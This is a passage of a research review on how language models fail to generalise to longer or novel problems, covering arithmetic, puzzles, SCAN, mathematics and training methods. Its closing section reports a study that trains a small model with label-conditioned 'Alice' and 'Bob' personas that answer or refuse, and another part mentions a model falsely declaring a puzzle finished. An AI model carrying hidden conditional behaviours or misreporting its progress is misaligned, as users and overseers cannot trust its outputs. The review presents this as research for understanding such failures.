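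The fits are better evidence for a threshold than for correlated errors. A version of the formula with uncorrelated errors, whose spread grows only with the square root of the length, fitted about equally well. The researchers did not measure attention inside the models, but they tried a prompt that labels each digit in a multiplication with a power of $x$ to make the digits easier to tell apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash with this prompt beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary one, as their explanation predicts. But the new prompt also splits the work into smaller steps, which might have helped.

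### Positions that training did not cover

The attention formula compares a query with each key but does not directly use the tokens' positions. Developers therefore usually add a position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. An absolute encoding gives each position its own list of numbers and adds it to the token's list. If no training text is longer than 20 tokens, the model has not been trained with the list for position 21, and at that position it may attend to arbitrary tokens. The model may also have to learn the same carrying step separately at every position.

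Relative encodings depend on the distance between two tokens instead. The rotary encoding, for example, turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$(R_iq)\cdot(R_jk)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}k),$$

so the score depends on position only through the difference $j-i$. A rule such as "look one column to the right" can then work anywhere in a number. But when a model with one-digit tokens reads two $n$-digit numbers separated by a plus sign, matching digits are $n+1$ tokens apart. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the model has never had to match digits 101 tokens apart, as a 100-digit sum requires.

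Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, reviews earlier attempts to make models work on longer problems. The Neural GPU, an early design, pushed internal values towards 0 and 1 so that small errors would not build up. Later researchers biased attention towards particular tokens or designed new position encodings, such as one that gives related digits the same position. Wei argues that these changes let models handle longer problems but did not remove the limit on length.

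Wei's alternative is a row of cells in which each cell takes input only from its neighbours and the same learned rule updates every cell. After each update, the program rounds every cell to one of a few symbols, which removes small errors, and it stops when nothing changes. A network with 99 parameters, trained on 16-bit binary sums, added million-bit numbers correctly. A random sum took 22 updates. Adding 1 to a string of a million 1s took 1,000,001 updates, because the carry had to cross every column.

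This network's rule does not use position, so position is not an obstacle for it. But Wei trained the network on the correct next state of each cell, so it did not have to discover the procedure from sums and their answers.

### Looped transformers and drifting states

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes a token. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more passes on a longer problem. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines two such designs, neither of which uses position encodings. In the paper's main task, the model starts from one item and follows a chain of relations to another, for example from a person to an employer to a city. Training covered chains of up to 11 relations and gave only the final answers.

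Both designs worked beyond that length. One keeps the current item in a fixed place at the end of the text and shifts its attention to the next relation on each pass. It still got every intermediate item right on 15-token inputs, although the longest training inputs had 12 tokens. The other design moves the intermediate item along the text from one relation to the next.

Both designs broke down on much longer inputs. In the design with a fixed place, accuracy on steps 12 to 19 of a 30-token input averaged 5.5%. When Liang and colleagues replaced the model's stored state with the one it had at the same stage of a 20-token version of the input, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations had not changed, so drift in the stored state caused most of the errors.

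A state can drift while its content stays correct. In the other design, the researchers could still read the right item from a state 97% of the time after extra passes, but the model could hardly use it. Its score for the next correct item fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the state raised the score to 0.698.

Neither design reliably recovered from an error. Let $h_k$ be the probability that step $k$ goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. Then all $K$ steps are right with probability

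$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-h_k),$$

and this holds whether or not the errors are independent. If $h_k$ always equals $p$, the result is $(1-p)^K$. If the state drifts, $h_k$ rises along the way. Suppose it is 0.0002 at the first step and grows by that amount at each step. Accuracy is then 99% after ten steps, 36% after 100 and under 2% after 200, compared with 90%, 37% and 13% for a constant 1%. These models had only three layers, so the experiments show that drift can happen but not how often it does in large language models.

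### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested unfamiliar problems separately from longer ones. They trained eight-layer transformers on random walks over several grid maps so that the models learned which points were neighbours. They then taught the models shortest paths on only one map. In the tests, a model received a start and an end point and had to write the directions without intermediate steps.

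On new maps, the models found more than 90% of the shortest paths that were no longer than those in training. Training on more pairs of points helped more than training on more paths per pair. With the same amount of data, models trained on one path for each of many pairs scored 94%, and models trained on 32 paths for each of fewer pairs scored 82%.

Performance was worse on longer paths, even on the training map. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts of familiar length and tested the parts separately.

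| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model solves a part on its own | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Model solves both parts separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Model solves the whole path | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The model solved 53% of the longest paths. It would have solved about 80% if the only cause of failure were the chance of an error in each part. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest answer, which should remove many independent errors, raised the success rate, but success still declined with length.

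Tong and colleagues call the extra failures recursive instability. A drifting state would explain them, but the researchers did not look for one inside the models. Unfamiliar positions are a less likely cause, because the random walks were much longer than any shortest path. Unfamiliar path lengths may still matter. Adding about 1% of training examples with 32 or 34 steps raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Examples with 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in larger numbers, and examples with 80 steps made things worse.

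### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a group at Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models fail on long problems because they cannot reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $n$ disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
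- In Checker Jumping, two groups of $n$ checkers swap places along a line, which takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps.

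Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that long answers can exceed output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not 13. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit does not explain failures at that size. Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that cut its list short to avoid making it too long.

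Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Stopping early cannot explain a wrong move in the middle of a list. A constant chance of error per move doesn't explain the difference well either, because the first error should then come at about the same point on average in both puzzles.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is decisive for the large puzzles. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so a score of zero gives no information about the model. However, Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

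Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model solved it even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, so that no single response had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

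*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, loses track of such a puzzle with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to move the fifth disk when the smallest disk should have moved. It continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 its output stated that the puzzle was finished, although the solution takes at least 127 moves.

Raju and Netrapalli gave models a ten-disk puzzle along with a rule for finding each move. In their fitted curves, accuracy fell to one half after about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stronger models got further, and the gradual decline looks more like the result of accumulating errors than a sudden loss of understanding.

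Models avoid most of these failures when they write a program instead of working through every step themselves. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it. Still, the result shows that a model can state a procedure it cannot reliably carry out step by step. Running code also greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's long addition in *AI-rithmetic*. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied its answer wrongly.

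### Telling slips from a wrong rule

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) retested two of the puzzles on newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2. They supplied the solution method and asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. This prevented long working from interfering with the model's output, but one wrong move still ruined the solution.

To catch slips, they asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led the others by three votes. Suppose a model is wrong with probability $e$ on each vote and always gives the same wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins with probability

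$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+(1-e)^3}.$$

If the error rate on a move is $e=0.08$, the chance that voting gives the wrong move is less than 0.1%. For $e=0.6$, it is 77%, so voting makes the error more likely. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, which is low enough for voting to work well. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were each wrong more than half the time on a few moves.

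With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping every time with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, 96% of the time with 16 and never with 17. Neither accumulating slips nor unfamiliar length can explain why it did so much better with 16 than with 15. The difficult moves varied from model to model, so the puzzle alone did not determine which moves were difficult. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 plan eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% of those with 17.

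An error that recurs at the same place on repeated attempts suggests a wrong rule rather than a slip, because slips occur in different places. A score that falls as problems get longer is not enough to distinguish the two, since longer problems may contain more of the cases that a narrow rule gets wrong. For example, the sorting models that failed on long lists also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers.

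A good fit to $(1-p)^n$ does not prove that a model's errors are random slips. A rule that checks only two columns for a carry makes errors that *AI-rithmetic* would count as close carries. In random sums, the digits that trigger these errors appear by chance, so the errors would look nearly independent. A tester can distinguish this rule from random slips by comparing sums of the same length, such as 99999 + 1 and 52341 + 1. A model that makes random slips at close carries will sometimes get 99999 + 1 right, but a model with the two-column rule will answer 99000 every time.

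## Known steps that fail in new combinations

A model makes a combination error when it can solve each part of a problem separately but fails when they are combined. Ordinary mistakes in the parts also lower the score on the combined problem, so a tester has to allow for them. Tong and colleagues did this when they split long paths in two.

### "Walk twice" and "jump twice"

Suppose a model learns to turn commands into actions from these examples:

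| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk | WALK |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| run | RUN |
| run twice | RUN RUN |
| jump | JUMP |

The model then receives the command "jump twice". If $t(x)$ stands for the actions that carry out the command $x$, the general rule is

$$t(x\text{ twice})=t(x)\,t(x),$$

which gives JUMP JUMP. But a list with one entry for each command fits the examples just as well, and it has no entry for "jump twice".

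Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran this test on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, such as "jump around right". The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the others right. When the researchers removed all the longer commands containing "jump" from the training set and kept "jump" itself, the best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right.

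The networks scored 90% on the same test with "turn left". Other commands, such as "walk left", also include a left turn, so the networks had practised that action within longer sequences, whereas they had only ever produced JUMP on its own. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the rest to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. A learner with the general rule would not need these examples. Researchers later tried convolutional networks, which did better on SCAN but still made unsystematic errors, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

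### The argument from systematicity

SCAN tests an idea from a 1988 article by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human abilities come in families. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.
2. Nobody understands just one of the two sentences, so systematicity is not an accident and needs an explanation.
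3. A mind that builds thoughts from symbols would explain it. Such a mind represents John, Mary and the relation of seeing separately, so it can arrange them either way.
4. A neural network need not represent these parts separately. It could learn "John saw Mary" as a whole without being able to represent "Mary saw John".
5. Neural networks therefore do not explain systematicity. At most, they describe how a brain might run a system of symbols.

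Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the original argument is compatible with a network behaving systematically. For example, a network could understand every sentence of a tiny language by storing them all in a list, but the list would not explain why every mind that understands one of the sentences also understands the others.

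One objection is that a symbolic system can also have gaps, for example if it has a rule against putting Mary first. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a symbolic system needs an extra rule to have such a gap, whereas a network can have gaps without one. The argument is therefore about what each kind of system does by default.

### A network trained on thousands of small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer on 100,000 sets of questions, each based on an invented grammar. Each grammar had four words for colours and three for operations on them. In one, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red, red, red. The network received 14 examples and then had to work out what new phrases meant, such as "wif fep". The words changed meaning from one grammar to the next, so the network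 could not succeed by memorising them.

Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the network the same test on a new grammar. People were correct 80.7% of the time. The network was correct 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and every time when they took its most probable answer. It also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as turning each word into exactly one colour. But the researchers had deliberately included such errors in its training, at about the rate people make them, which explains much of the resemblance.

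Lake and Baroni also trained a network on SCAN while repeatedly swapping the meanings of words. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. However, the network failed every time a command needed a longer sequence of actions than any in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method does not automatically handle tasks unlike those the network has practised.

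### Three levels of failure

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of Lake and Baroni's network that was trained only on correct answers. They found failures within one grammar, between different choices of words and colours, and between grammars with different operations.

The network was tested on 100 new phrases from the original test grammar, each with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. One difficult phrase had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives three blues. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network was right for 46% of the assignments, although it had succeeded on an almost identical phrase with blue in place of red.

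Accuracy depended on the choice of colour, though it should not have. On this phrase, it was 62% when the colour the network had seen only on its own was green, and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "thrice" to mean other numbers of repetitions. Every operation in training had produced between two and eight colours. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to output it just once. When they retrained it without operations that produced four colours, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer outputs.

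### Does the reply succeed?

The two sides use "systematic" differently. For Lake and Baroni, a network meets the challenge if it handles new combinations about as well as people do and makes similar errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas also require an explanation of why a system that can handle one combination can handle the others made from the same parts.

The reply shows that the network is not perfectly systematic. The difficult phrases use the same grammar and examples as the original test, and a system that applied the general rules would not do worse with yellow than with green. The reply is weaker evidence against the claim that the network is human-like, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. People got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, so they might find some of the new phrases hard too. Lake and Baroni had also acknowledged the kind of limit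 that the network shows when it fails to repeat a colour nine times, though its failure with four repetitions is harder to excuse.

Goodale and Mascarenhas are also right that Fodor and Pylyshyn's question remains open, because Lake and Baroni say that their network's systematicity comes from its training, not its architecture. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current networks of ordinary design do not behave systematically. Experiments on one kind of network with 1.4 million parameters cannot support such a broad conclusion.

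### Matched problems in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, extended this kind of test to mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators, each designed around one method, which let them control what a model practised before a test. They distinguish three kinds of generalisation:

| Kind | Example of training | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder problem | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
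| Compositional: two methods together | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961, and separately find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a new method | Find the roots of a cubic by trying fractions | Solve an equation that has no fractions as roots |

Each experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems. In the compositional experiments, the model practised on 500 problems of each type but none that needed both methods.

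Exploratory generalisation improved most after training. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on puzzles as hard as those in training, and the trained model solved 83% of harder ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on problems as hard as those in training and by 8 points on harder ones. Accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3%, even when training included problems just one level easier.

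Compositional gains were typically below 6 points. One test combines finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) with counting cases. It asks how many choices of whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ from 3 to 10 give this matrix rank 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\1&a&b\\2&1&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Working out the rank for all $8^3=512$ choices would take a long time. A better way is to calculate the determinant, which is zero exactly when the rank is below 3:

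$$a^3-2ab+2b^2+c(1-2a).$$

Only $a=3$, $b=4$, $c=7$ makes this zero, so the answer is 511. A model that can find the rank of a given matrix and count arrangements of letters may still fail to treat the rank as a condition on unknown numbers. The test therefore requires both practised skills and an idea that neither type of training problem taught.

Some of the individual skills were also weak. Training raised accuracy on counting patterns in words from 6% to only 16%, so failures on problems that needed this skill were not necessarily combination errors. Yet accuracy on problems combining this skill with rotating polygons rose from 5% to 20%, one of the largest gains. When Sun and colleagues replaced both training skills with unrelated ones, accuracy on the same test fell to 2%. They conclude that training on skills helps only if the skills are closely related. Each compositional test had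 only 20 to 50 problems, so a difference of a few points could come from one or two answers.

### When a new method is needed

In the transformative tests, accuracy often stayed at 0%. One problem is to solve

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0.$$

In training, the model could find the roots of polynomials by trying fractions, but no fraction solves this equation. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns it into

$$t^5-\frac{32}{t^5}=4,$$

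which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$. Its solutions are $t^5=8$ and $t^5=-4$, and both give $x=2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196. Nothing in the training problems suggests this substitution.

Other tests in this group do not really need a new method. One asks for the integral of

$$(1+x+x^2+x^3+x^4)(1-x+x^2-x^3+x^4).$$

The odd powers cancel, but a model can also get the right answer by multiplying out the brackets and integrating each term, as it did in training. A low score on such problems is therefore not clear evidence that a model cannot change methods.

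In one case, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 40% after training. It had practised finding the ranks of matrices of arbitrary numbers, and the test used matrices with 1s and 0s in a chessboard pattern, which have rank 2 because they have only two different rows. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a familiar approach and reduce exploration of others.

### Why the parts do not combine

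One cause is that the parts never appear together in training. A rule that produces JUMP only when "jump" stands alone then adds nothing to the model's training error. The internal representations in Lake and Baroni's recurrent network fit this explanation, since the network had not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "run" and "look". The cosine similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), but the training command most similar to "jump" scored only 0.15.

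Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model has learned separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested models on questions that required two skills, recalling learned facts and using facts given in the prompt. Models trained directly on correct answers to such questions scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only in models that had first mastered each skill separately.

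*Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. This training helped greatly if the model had already trained on worked examples of two-part chains, but not if it had seen only single problems.

These results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct combination only if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed on about 47% of problems. If the chance is 0.01%, this happens on only about 0.6% of problems, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Two models with the same individual skills could therefore respond very differently to the same training if one initially combines those skills correctly more often.

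Learned steps can also interfere with each other. To sort numbers, a model should compare their lengths first, then their leading digits, and use later digits only to break ties. Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers learned several of these comparisons at once. Their errors often mixed digits from two numbers, for example by turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Such errors occurred in 6.6% of lists where the hundreds and units digits pointed to opposite orders, as in this example, compared with 3.6% of lists where they agreed. The models could use both comparisons but had not learned which should take priority.

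Sometimes nothing in the problem indicates which skill to use at each step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that models need to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. Failure to do this is close to a selection error. If the model succeeds when given the order of the steps, the difficulty was in choosing the steps, not in passing results between them.

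Whether a model can combine known steps also depends on the structure of the solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to produce solutions with structures they had not seen in training, but they continued to have trouble when most of the operations were on the right, as in $20-(3\times(4+1))$. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "20 −" before the calculation that makes this a good choice.

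### New combinations in current models

In 2025, Sun and colleagues also gave their compositional tests to larger reasoning models without training them further, and o3-mini and o4-mini did well on the tests involving matrix rank and polynomials. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore do not establish a general limit on language models.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on chains of three mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning on single problems, the models solved 40% to 70% of the chains. After training on chains of two, they solved 69% to 80%. The models could often combine steps without training on chains, but less reliably.

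AI systems also solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026. They could not have copied the proofs from their training data, because nobody had found them before. A new proof may need new ideas, but it also has to combine known results and techniques in a way that mathematicians had not. This is strong evidence that at least some AI systems can produce useful new combinations.

Combination errors may still be common despite these successes. A system needs only one correct proof to solve an open problem, however many attempts fail, while a benchmark usually counts the failures too. A system that finds the right combination once in 100 independent attempts would score about 1% on a benchmark but have a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 500 attempts. If it can check its attempts reliably, it may solve a problem that it would almost always get wrong on the first try.

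## Changes to training and use that reduce these errors

Developers can try to reduce these errors by changing the examples and rewards used in training, or by later changing the prompt and the tools a model can use. Most changes reduce only some kinds of error. For instance, more varied examples made small models rely less on shortcuts, but a model that has learned the right rule can still make a mistake in a long sum.

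### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards any solution that passes a check. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how far each method's benefits extend beyond the training problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 64 programming-contest problems and tested it on problems at five distances from the training set.

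| Test problems | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26% | 61% | 60% |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| The same tasks with a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Other problems from the same family of methods | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| Problems chosen without regard to the training set | 22% | 22% | 35% |

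The researchers compared the two methods at the point where each model solved about 60% of the 64 training problems. Otherwise, a method might seem to generalise better only because it had learned the training problems better.

In one training problem, a girl crosses a maze two cells high and up to 100,000 cells long. Cells turn to lava and back, and after each change the program must decide whether a route remains. The new version has a trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen, and the same method solves both. Searching the whole maze after every change would take too long, so the program keeps count of the pairs of blocked cells that touch across the two rows, at a side or a corner. The route is cut exactly when there is at least one such pair, and each change affects at most three pairs.

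Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify failed solutions by cause of failure. On the original problems, the number that used the wrong algorithm fell from 116 before training to 62 after fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning. When the problems had new stories, the number fell from 177 to 172 after fine-tuning and 125 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore reduced these errors almost only on problems with the original stories, while reinforcement learning kept much of its benefit with new stories.

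The classification is less exact than these counts suggest. The untrained model solved about the same share of problems with either story, yet GPT-5.2 found 61 more wrong algorithms with the new stories. It also found 39 fewer solutions that used the right kind of algorithm but misrepresented the problem, so it may have applied the two categories differently to the new stories. Together, the two categories contain 228 failures on the new stories before training, 216 after fine-tuning and 170 after reinforcement learning, which supports the same conclusion.

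Some of the errors after fine-tuning came from the solutions the model had to copy. After fine-tuning on the reference solutions in Python, 17.6% of the model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions instead, 6.8% failed to compile. This version also scored 29% and 31% on the two most distant sets of problems, close to the results of reinforcement learning.

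Adding hints to training problems made reinforcement learning faster, but the model did worse on other problems from the same family. When each training problem included the key idea or pseudocode, the model learned 60% of the problems in 60 to 70 steps instead of 170. It solved only 22% to 23% of the other problems, compared with 33% without hints.

Reinforcement learning still left most of the selection errors on new stories. Its advantage on distant problems may also depend on the small training set, because the two methods did about equally well there with 256 training problems. Reinforcement learning kept a clear lead in C++ and a smaller one on new stories.

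On problems with new stories, a matching worked example in the prompt helped more than either kind of training. When the prompt contained the original problem and its solution, the untrained model solved 63% of these problems. With the code and pseudocode, and a note that the two problems had identical solution logic, it solved 80%. An example that did not match the problem lowered accuracy on the most distant problems from 22% to 10%.

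A person or program must therefore choose the example. A language model that read all 64 training problems picked the right one for every new story, while a program that compared the texts for similarity picked it only 47.5% of the time.

### Training on intermediate states

In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) tried to prevent the drift that can build up over many steps by training models on the exact state of the problem after each step, as well as on the answer. Small extra networks read the state from the model's internal activations, and training penalises the model when their readings are wrong.

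In Gokul and Meher's first task, a program folds a sheet of paper and punches a hole through it, and the model has to work out which cells have holes. In the second, the program shifts the rows and columns of a grid. They trained the models on programs of one to four steps and tested them on programs of five to eight steps and, separately, on larger sheets and grids. They tried each kind of training with absolute position encodings and with rotary ones, which use the distance between tokens.

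| Position encoding | Trained on intermediate states | Folding, 5–8 steps | Grid shifts, 5–8 steps | Folding, larger sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | no | 2.1% | 9.3% | 17.1% |
| Absolute | yes | 2.6% | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Rotary | no | 65.1% | 57.5% | 19.1% |
| Rotary | yes | 66.7% | 59.8% | 19.6% |

The rotary encoding accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Longer programs put steps at positions that did not occur in training, and training on the correct states for shorter programs does not solve that problem. With rotary encodings, training on states added about two percentage points. The benefit was larger in a model with 26 million parameters, where accuracy on folding rose from 54.6% to 62.8%, but absent in one with 3.5 million.

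Even the combination only delayed the failure. In a version of the folding experiment with less training, the combination scored 85% at five steps, 22% at seven and 7% at eight, while the rotary encoding alone scored 84%, 18% and 9%. Neither change helped with larger sheets, possibly because the token for the new size had never appeared in training.

Gokul and Meher also trained models on random, shuffled or partly wrong states, and these models did badly. But they all used absolute encodings, with which even correct states made no difference, so these results do not show that the states have to be exact.

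In a smaller experiment on eight textbook algorithms, training on states clearly helped with only one, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for finding a word in a text. Accuracy rose from 25% to 54% on familiar problems and from 18% to 35% on unfamiliar ones. Results for the other seven changed by no more than a percentage point, and two of these stayed at zero regardless of the training. Gokul and Meher ran this experiment only once. They suggest that the steps of the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method most resemble the exact states in their other tasks.

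### Spelling out every step

An older approach puts the whole procedure in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) called this algorithmic prompting in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, and used Codex, OpenAI's language model for programming.

Ordinary worked examples can leave the rule unclear. In 182 + 376, the units add to 8 and produce no carry, while the tens add to 15 and produce one. A model could learn to carry whenever a column reaches 10, or it could learn that the second column always produces a carry. The researchers' prompt removes this ambiguity by explaining every carry and showing the calculation behind it. Each step also copies out the remaining digits, so the model can always work on the last digit instead of finding one in the middle of a number.

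The prompt explained three sums with answers of up to five digits. Codex then solved 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% when the examples had no explanation. The explanations help rule out narrow rules, and the small steps reduce execution errors. Accuracy was lower for subtraction, at 65.6% on 14-digit answers. The method requires someone who can write out the right procedure, and the detailed steps take up so much text that the researchers could not test longer sums.

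Zhou and colleagues then put a wrong digit into every calculation step in the examples, and accuracy fell to almost zero. It fell only slightly when a minority of the steps had errors. The model could apparently ignore occasional mistakes but followed a consistently wrong procedure.

### What written working and code can repair

The formula for independent slips, $(1-p)^n$, assumes that the model has chosen a suitable method. If it does so only with probability $s$, it solves the problem with probability

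$$s(1-p)^n.$$

Writing out each step can make $p$ smaller, and running a program can bring it close to zero for calculations. But accuracy cannot rise above $s$ unless the model also gets better at choosing the method.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues separates the two effects. They gave Codex about 50 word problems that needed only addition but had large numbers. In one version the model did everything itself, and in the other it passed each sum to a second copy that had the detailed addition prompt.

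| | Model does the sums itself | Model passes the sums on |
|---|---|---|
| Solution set up correctly | 70.6% | 57.7% |
| Additions correct | 61.9% | 98.4% |
| Whole problem correct | 27.4% | 55.8% |

If each problem needs two additions, the formula gives $0.706\times0.619^2$, or 27%, for the first version and $0.577\times0.984^2$, or 56%, for the second. Both are close to the measured results. Addition is almost perfect in the second version, so nearly all the remaining failures come from errors in setting up the problem. The model set up problems less accurately than in the first version, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to interference from the special tokens it had to write to call the second copy.

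A program will also carry out the wrong method if the model chooses it, as most of the models' programs did on the trap problem about two balls on a frictionless surface. Written reasoning can help if it leads the model to check that a method's conditions hold before using it, but it did not eliminate failures on such traps.

### When training changes which behaviour appears

A model can get better results in training without learning a better procedure. It may have had several behaviours from the start and learned to use one of them more often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens.

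The experiment used easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Fine-tuning taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, two behaviours. As "Alice", the model answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B. As "Bob", it does the reverse. It begins each response with one of these names, and after fine-tuning it chose each about half the time.

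The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions had label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. In both cases, the model could still answer the questions when they had the label used in training, so it had not forgotten the science.

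A simple model explains the result. Let $w_i$ be the probability that the model uses behaviour $i$, and $r_i$ the average reward that this behaviour earns in training. The average reward over all behaviours is $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$. Suppose that training leaves the behaviours alone and changes only a score $\eta_i$ for each, which softmax turns into the probability $w_i$. Then the score changes at the rate

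$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

On questions with label A, the behaviour Alice receives above-average reward and the behaviour Bob receives below-average reward, so training shifts probability to Alice. What either behaviour does on questions with label B does not affect the calculation.

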